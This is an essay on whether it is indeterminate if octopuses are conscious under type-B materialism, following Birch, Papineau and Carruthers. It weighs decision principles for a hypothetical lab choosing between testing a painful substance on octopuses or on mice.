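The physicalists Birch has in mind are type-B materialists. They think experiences are physical, but that phenomenal concepts reveal nothing about the physical nature of experiences, which is why zombies are conceivable. They then have to explain how "conscious" comes to refer to one physical property and not another.

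Our beliefs help determine what most words refer to. For example, the belief that platypuses are egg-laying mammals helps connect the word "platypus" with platypuses. Experts can help too, so a man with very odd ideas about arthritis can still talk about arthritis because his doctor knows what it is. But type-B materialists think that many of our beliefs about consciousness are false, such as the belief that introspection shows us its whole nature. We can't leave it to experts to determine what "consciousness" refers to either, since they refer us back to our own experiences in their textbooks.

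That leaves the fact that people reliably apply the word "conscious" to those of their own states that have a certain property, but more than one property fits. Birch calls the two main candidates F and N. F is functional, and might be something like making information widely available in the brain. N is the particular mechanism that does this in humans, and it probably depends on the neocortex, a part of the brain that evolved after mammals split from other animals. Every human state that we call conscious has both properties. An octopus almost certainly lacks N but may have F.

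Birch's argument, applied to the octopus, is this:

1. Interests that register in conscious experience deserve higher priority than those of a similar non-conscious being.
2. Whether an octopus has such interests depends on whether the states in which it treats things as good or bad are conscious.
3. "Conscious" is indeterminate between N, which an octopus lacks, and F, which it has.
4. So it is indeterminate whether an octopus's interests deserve the higher priority.

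The foetus in the gradual series might be near the edge of a blurred boundary, but the octopus is well inside one boundary and well outside another. Birch calls the foetus's kind of indeterminacy mild because he expects few living species to be near the edge, and the octopus's kind radical because it could also affect birds, reptiles, fish, crabs and insects.

### Why no experiment would help

The third step builds on Papineau's point about brain tissue and its function from *Prospects for the Scientific Study of Phenomenal Consciousness* (2002), a chapter of *Thinking about Consciousness*. In a later article, *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, he explains why we can't use experiments to choose between the candidates.

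Scientists can rule out many candidates for what pain is by looking for something that is present whenever people say they are in pain and absent whenever they deny it. Neural activity that occurs only in stabbing pains can't be pain, for example, because people report other pains without it. But scientists can't use human reports to work out whether pain is a physical process or the structure that the process always produces in humans. Papineau imagines testing a silicon copy of a person, which has the structure but not the process. If we prick it, it will say "I am in pain" whether pain is the process or the structure, so its report can't settle the question, and an octopus can't make a report at all.

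Papineau concludes that not even God could tell whether the copy is in pain, and Blackmore (2003) explains in *No way into Moggy's mind* that the same goes for octopuses. Papineau thinks there is no fact to find because our concepts get their meaning by tracking human experiences, and both properties sort those experiences in the same way. He says it would be a mistake to infer this merely from our failure to find one.

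Papineau tries to make this easier to accept by saying that the copy "definitely feels as it does", and that only whether our word applies is unsettled. Katalin Balog, reviewing *Thinking About Consciousness, by David Papineau*, finds this confusing. When we hesitate to call a man bald, we can still say how many hairs he has. If there is a definite fact about how the copy feels, we should be able to say or at least conceive what it is, but none of our phenomenal concepts captures it. Papineau's best reply is probably that the definite facts are the physical ones. But then "feels as it does" is more reassuring than it should be, since there are definite physical facts about a stone too. When he turns from pain to consciousness in general, he speaks of the copy's "mode of being" instead.

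One could also resist the indeterminacy. The philosopher Nicholas Shea points out that we use the concept of consciousness to make predictions. Someone who consciously sees a face, for instance, is much more likely to remember it later. Perhaps "conscious" refers to whichever property explains why such predictions succeed. Birch replies that F and N explain this success equally well, F in terms of thought and memory and N in terms of neurons.

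In a review of Peter Carruthers's *Human and Animal Minds* (2019), Simon suggests that our words may refer to whichever nearby property is most natural, even if the way we use them doesn't single it out. "Conscious" would then have a definite meaning, though we might not know what it was. Kammerer, following Birch, objects that a neural kind and a functional kind are both candidates, and neither is a better candidate than the other. That is a good reason to doubt Simon's proposal, but it assumes that the two kinds are about equally natural, which nobody has shown.

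### A hundred octopuses or forty mice

Suppose a laboratory has to test a painful substance on either 100 octopuses or 40 mice. Assume that the substance causes equal pain in every animal it hurts. Mice are mammals, so assume also that they have both F and N, and that each mouse counts for 1 on either reading of "conscious". An octopus counts for 1 if the word refers to F, and for 0 if it refers to N. Sparing the octopuses therefore means doing 40 units of harm to the mice on either reading.

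Sparing the octopuses prevents 100 units of harm on the first reading and none on the second, with a loss of 40 units on either. If nothing makes one reading correct, the laboratory still has to decide whether to spare them, but so far it has no basis for deciding.

Birch considers four principles for turning indeterminate moral facts into a definite decision.

| Principle | What an octopus counts for | Whom the laboratory should spare |
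|---|---|---|
| Choose either reading, then stick to it | 1 or 0 | Either group |
| Treat indeterminate cases as conscious | 1 | The octopuses |
| As above, but definitely conscious animals always come first | Something, but never enough to outweigh a mouse | The mice |
| As above, but definitely conscious animals count *m* times as much | 1/*m* | The octopuses if *m* is below 2.5, the mice if it is above |

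The first adapts the philosopher Robert Williams's proposal that a choice is permissible unless it is definitely wrong. A director who chooses N may use the octopuses. But because of that one arbitrary decision, she must also disregard birds and fish whenever their interests conflict with a mammal's, for the rest of her career.

Birch makes this more uncomfortable by imagining a species of bird that evolves a human capacity for introspection and ethics. The birds form a concept of consciousness from their own experiences, but nothing settles whether it refers to F or to the mechanism that produces F in bird brains. They choose the bird mechanism. Under the first principle, they do nothing wrong when they then treat humans as non-conscious.

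The second principle, which counts octopuses fully, avoids this. Birch objects that it ignores whether a being is definitely conscious. If we can save only one of two beings from torture, and only one of them is definitely conscious, it seems we should save that one.

The last two principles are consistent with this thought, but they favour mice because mice share our kind of neurons, and the birds could use the same reasoning against us. Under the third, one mouse outweighs a million octopuses. The fourth is less extreme, but someone has to choose *m*. A laboratory that sets it at 2.4 will use different animals from one that sets it at 2.6, and neither has a reason for its figure.

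Birch finds all four options troubling. He says it would be wishful thinking to conclude from this that type-B materialism is false, but he thinks we may have a reason to hope that some other view is true.

His objection to the second principle seems weaker than the others. Mice are definitely conscious only because humans built the concept of consciousness from human experiences, and mice have brains like ours. If birds had built it from their own experiences, sparrows would be the definite case and mice the indeterminate one. It is hard to see why the concept's origin should give a mouse's pain priority over a sparrow's. When we imagine two people drowning, one definitely conscious and one about whom there is no fact, we probably picture the second as someone who may feel nothing, which treats the case as if there were a fact we didn't know.

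### Why not call it fifty-fifty?

If we gave each reading a probability of 0.5, the octopuses would count for 50, which is more than 40, so the laboratory should spare them.

This would make sense if there were a hidden fact about whether octopuses are conscious. Ned Block thinks there is one, though we may never know it. Someone who agrees with him and has no idea what the fact is can reasonably treat the choice as a bet. Using the mice does 40 units of harm for certain, while using the octopuses does an expected 50.

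She would also have a reason to look for better information. Suppose a test could show whether octopuses are conscious. There is a 50% chance it would show that they are, in which case she would use the mice and do 40 units of harm. Otherwise she would use the octopuses and do none. The test would cut the expected harm from 40 units to 20, so it would be worth running even if it harmed as many as 19 extra mice. But if there is no fact about whether octopuses are conscious, the test could reveal nothing, and harming even one mouse for it would be pointless.

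Mole, in *Supervaluation for Papineau's Phenomenal Concepts*, suggests how Papineau can talk about an indeterminate concept without contradicting himself. We can count a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. "An octopus is either conscious or not" is then true, because it holds both on the reading of "conscious" that includes octopuses and on the one that doesn't. But "an octopus is conscious" isn't true, and neither is "an octopus is not conscious", because each holds on only one reading. Giving each a probability of 0.5 treats them as two ways the world might be, when they are two ways of describing the same world.

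The figure of 0.5 also depends on how we count the readings. Papineau thinks human pain goes along with properties at several levels, including the physiological, the neuronal and the computational. If an octopus had only one of these three, and we gave each reading equal weight, the figure would fall to a third. The octopuses would then count for about 33, and the laboratory should spare the mice.

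A weight of 0.5 might still be a reasonable compromise. A court may split a field between two neighbours because the old deeds don't settle who owns it, without thinking that each has an even chance of owning it. But the laboratory would have to defend the weight as fair. Birch's complaint about the choice of *m* also applies, since giving octopuses a weight of 0.5 is the same as setting *m* at 2.

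In practice a laboratory director would face uncertainty and indeterminacy together. Whether an octopus has F is an ordinary scientific question, so she can assign it a probability. Suppose she puts the probability at 0.7 and gives a being with F but not N a weight of *w*. The octopuses then count for 70*w*, which exceeds 40 only if *w* is above about 0.57. Better experiments might change the 0.7, but she couldn't use them to determine what *w* should be.

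### "Nothing lights up"

Carruthers also thinks there is no fact about whether an octopus is conscious, but this doesn't trouble him. In *The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), a post on The Brains Blog, he starts from global workspace theory. The adult human brain either broadcasts a perception to its systems for reasoning, reporting and planning or it doesn't, so each perception is definitely conscious or definitely not. Other animals broadcast information to systems that resemble ours only in some respects, and our concept of consciousness doesn't settle how much resemblance is enough. So his candidates are mostly broader and narrower functional descriptions, whereas Birch's are a function and the neurons that carry it out.

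Carruthers gives a second argument in *The Positive Semantic Argument*. Someone looking for a house says, "This is the sort of neighbourhood where we should live," but can't explain what sort she means. Another neighbourhood is of that sort if she would say the same after seeing it. Likewise, asking whether an octopus has states of *this* sort, the sort I have, means asking what I would judge if my ways of judging experiences were at work in its mind. But a mind that could make such judgements would no longer be an octopus's mind, so he thinks the question has no answer.

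Carruthers accepts that the same is true of human infants, but on Birch's argument babies are definitely conscious if they have both F and N. Hardly anyone will conclude from Carruthers's view that it might be all right to hurt a baby. A reader can take this as a sign that he is wrong about babies, or that he is right that little depends on consciousness.

*Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* presents two problems for Carruthers's view. First, he applies a double standard by letting no scientific discovery challenge the intuition that consciousness doesn't come in degrees, while expecting us to give up the intuition that there is always a fact about whether a being is conscious. Second, consciousness may depend on some core broadcasting mechanism, which an animal could definitely have or lack. Black, in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy*, objects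 that Carruthers's argument extends easily to other cognitive theories of consciousness and so proves too much.

Even if Carruthers is right that nothing settles whether an octopus is conscious, this wouldn't matter on his account, because no extra property appears when a state counts as conscious. In his words, "nothing lights up". If we knew everything about how an octopus perceives, learns and chooses, and exactly how that compares with what we do, then there would be nothing left to know about its mind. In slides for a 2018 talk, *The problem of animal consciousness*, he recommends that we stop asking whether animals are conscious and ask instead how their minds work, and how much minds that work that way matter.

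### What the octopus wants

Carruthers gave part of an answer to the moral question in *Sympathy and Subjectivity* (1999), where he argues that the most basic mental harm is a thwarted desire, not anything felt. Animals could therefore deserve sympathy even if their mental states had no felt quality. In his 2019 book, he adds that although we are conscious of our active desires, they matter because they are desires.

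On this approach, the laboratory would ask how strongly each animal wants to avoid the substance, how long the effects last and what else they stop it from doing. Crook's experiment already provides some evidence, since her octopuses avoided one chamber and preferred another. The answers wouldn't depend on whether "conscious" means F or N. If an octopus's frustrated desires mattered 0.6 times as much as a mouse's, the octopuses would count for 60 and the laboratory should spare them. But nobody knows how to compare the two animals' desires so precisely, and 0.6 would itself be partly a moral judgement.

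Birch thinks desires and values aren't enough. In one experiment, larger sums of money seemed to motivate people more even when pictures of the money flashed by too quickly for them to notice. If people can value something unconsciously, perhaps an octopus does so all the time, and we still want to know whether it feels anything.

Once we know that an octopus has F and lacks N, only a dualist can think there is anything more to find out about whether it is conscious. The higher priority principle then seems less secure, at least if Geoffrey Lee is right that we discount non-conscious pain because it seems nothing like real pain.

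Simon expected Carruthers to say that if scientists who know all the candidate properties shouldn't go on asking which of them is really consciousness, perhaps moral philosophers shouldn't either. But Carruthers argues only that some reasonable accounts of why pain is bad don't mention consciousness. A utilitarian who thinks that only conscious pleasure and pain matter can keep her view if she accepts that for some pains there is no fact about whether they are bad.

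For a physicalist who accepts the indeterminacy, it seems better to decide how to treat octopuses directly by their capacities. Choosing between F and N means choosing which similarity to humans should count, and it is more honest to give moral reasons for that choice than to present it as a discovery about what "conscious" means. For example, Birch's birds can learn, suffer setbacks and care about their future much as we do, and it is hard to believe that their lack of a neocortex should count against them. This is a reason to use F rather than N as a guide to how we treat octopuses, even if it doesn't show that F is consciousness.

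But F isn't the only functional property that might matter, and very simple systems have something like desires. Carruthers tries to exclude them by requiring states with internal structure, like that of a map, which interact in ways that depend on this structure (quoted in the notes of the *Consciousness And Moral Status Reading Group*, 2020). The group still wondered why a mouse should matter more than a Furby, an electronic toy that seems to want things, and someone suggested that perhaps it shouldn't. Most people will want a stricter test, and they will have to say which capacities it should require without appealing to whether a system is conscious.

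A dualist can't settle the matter this way. She thinks there is a hidden fact about whether the octopus is conscious, and that this fact may matter most, so she needs a probability. A director who isn't sure whether dualism is true therefore has a reason to give the fifty-fifty calculation some weight, in proportion to how likely she thinks it is that such a fact exists.
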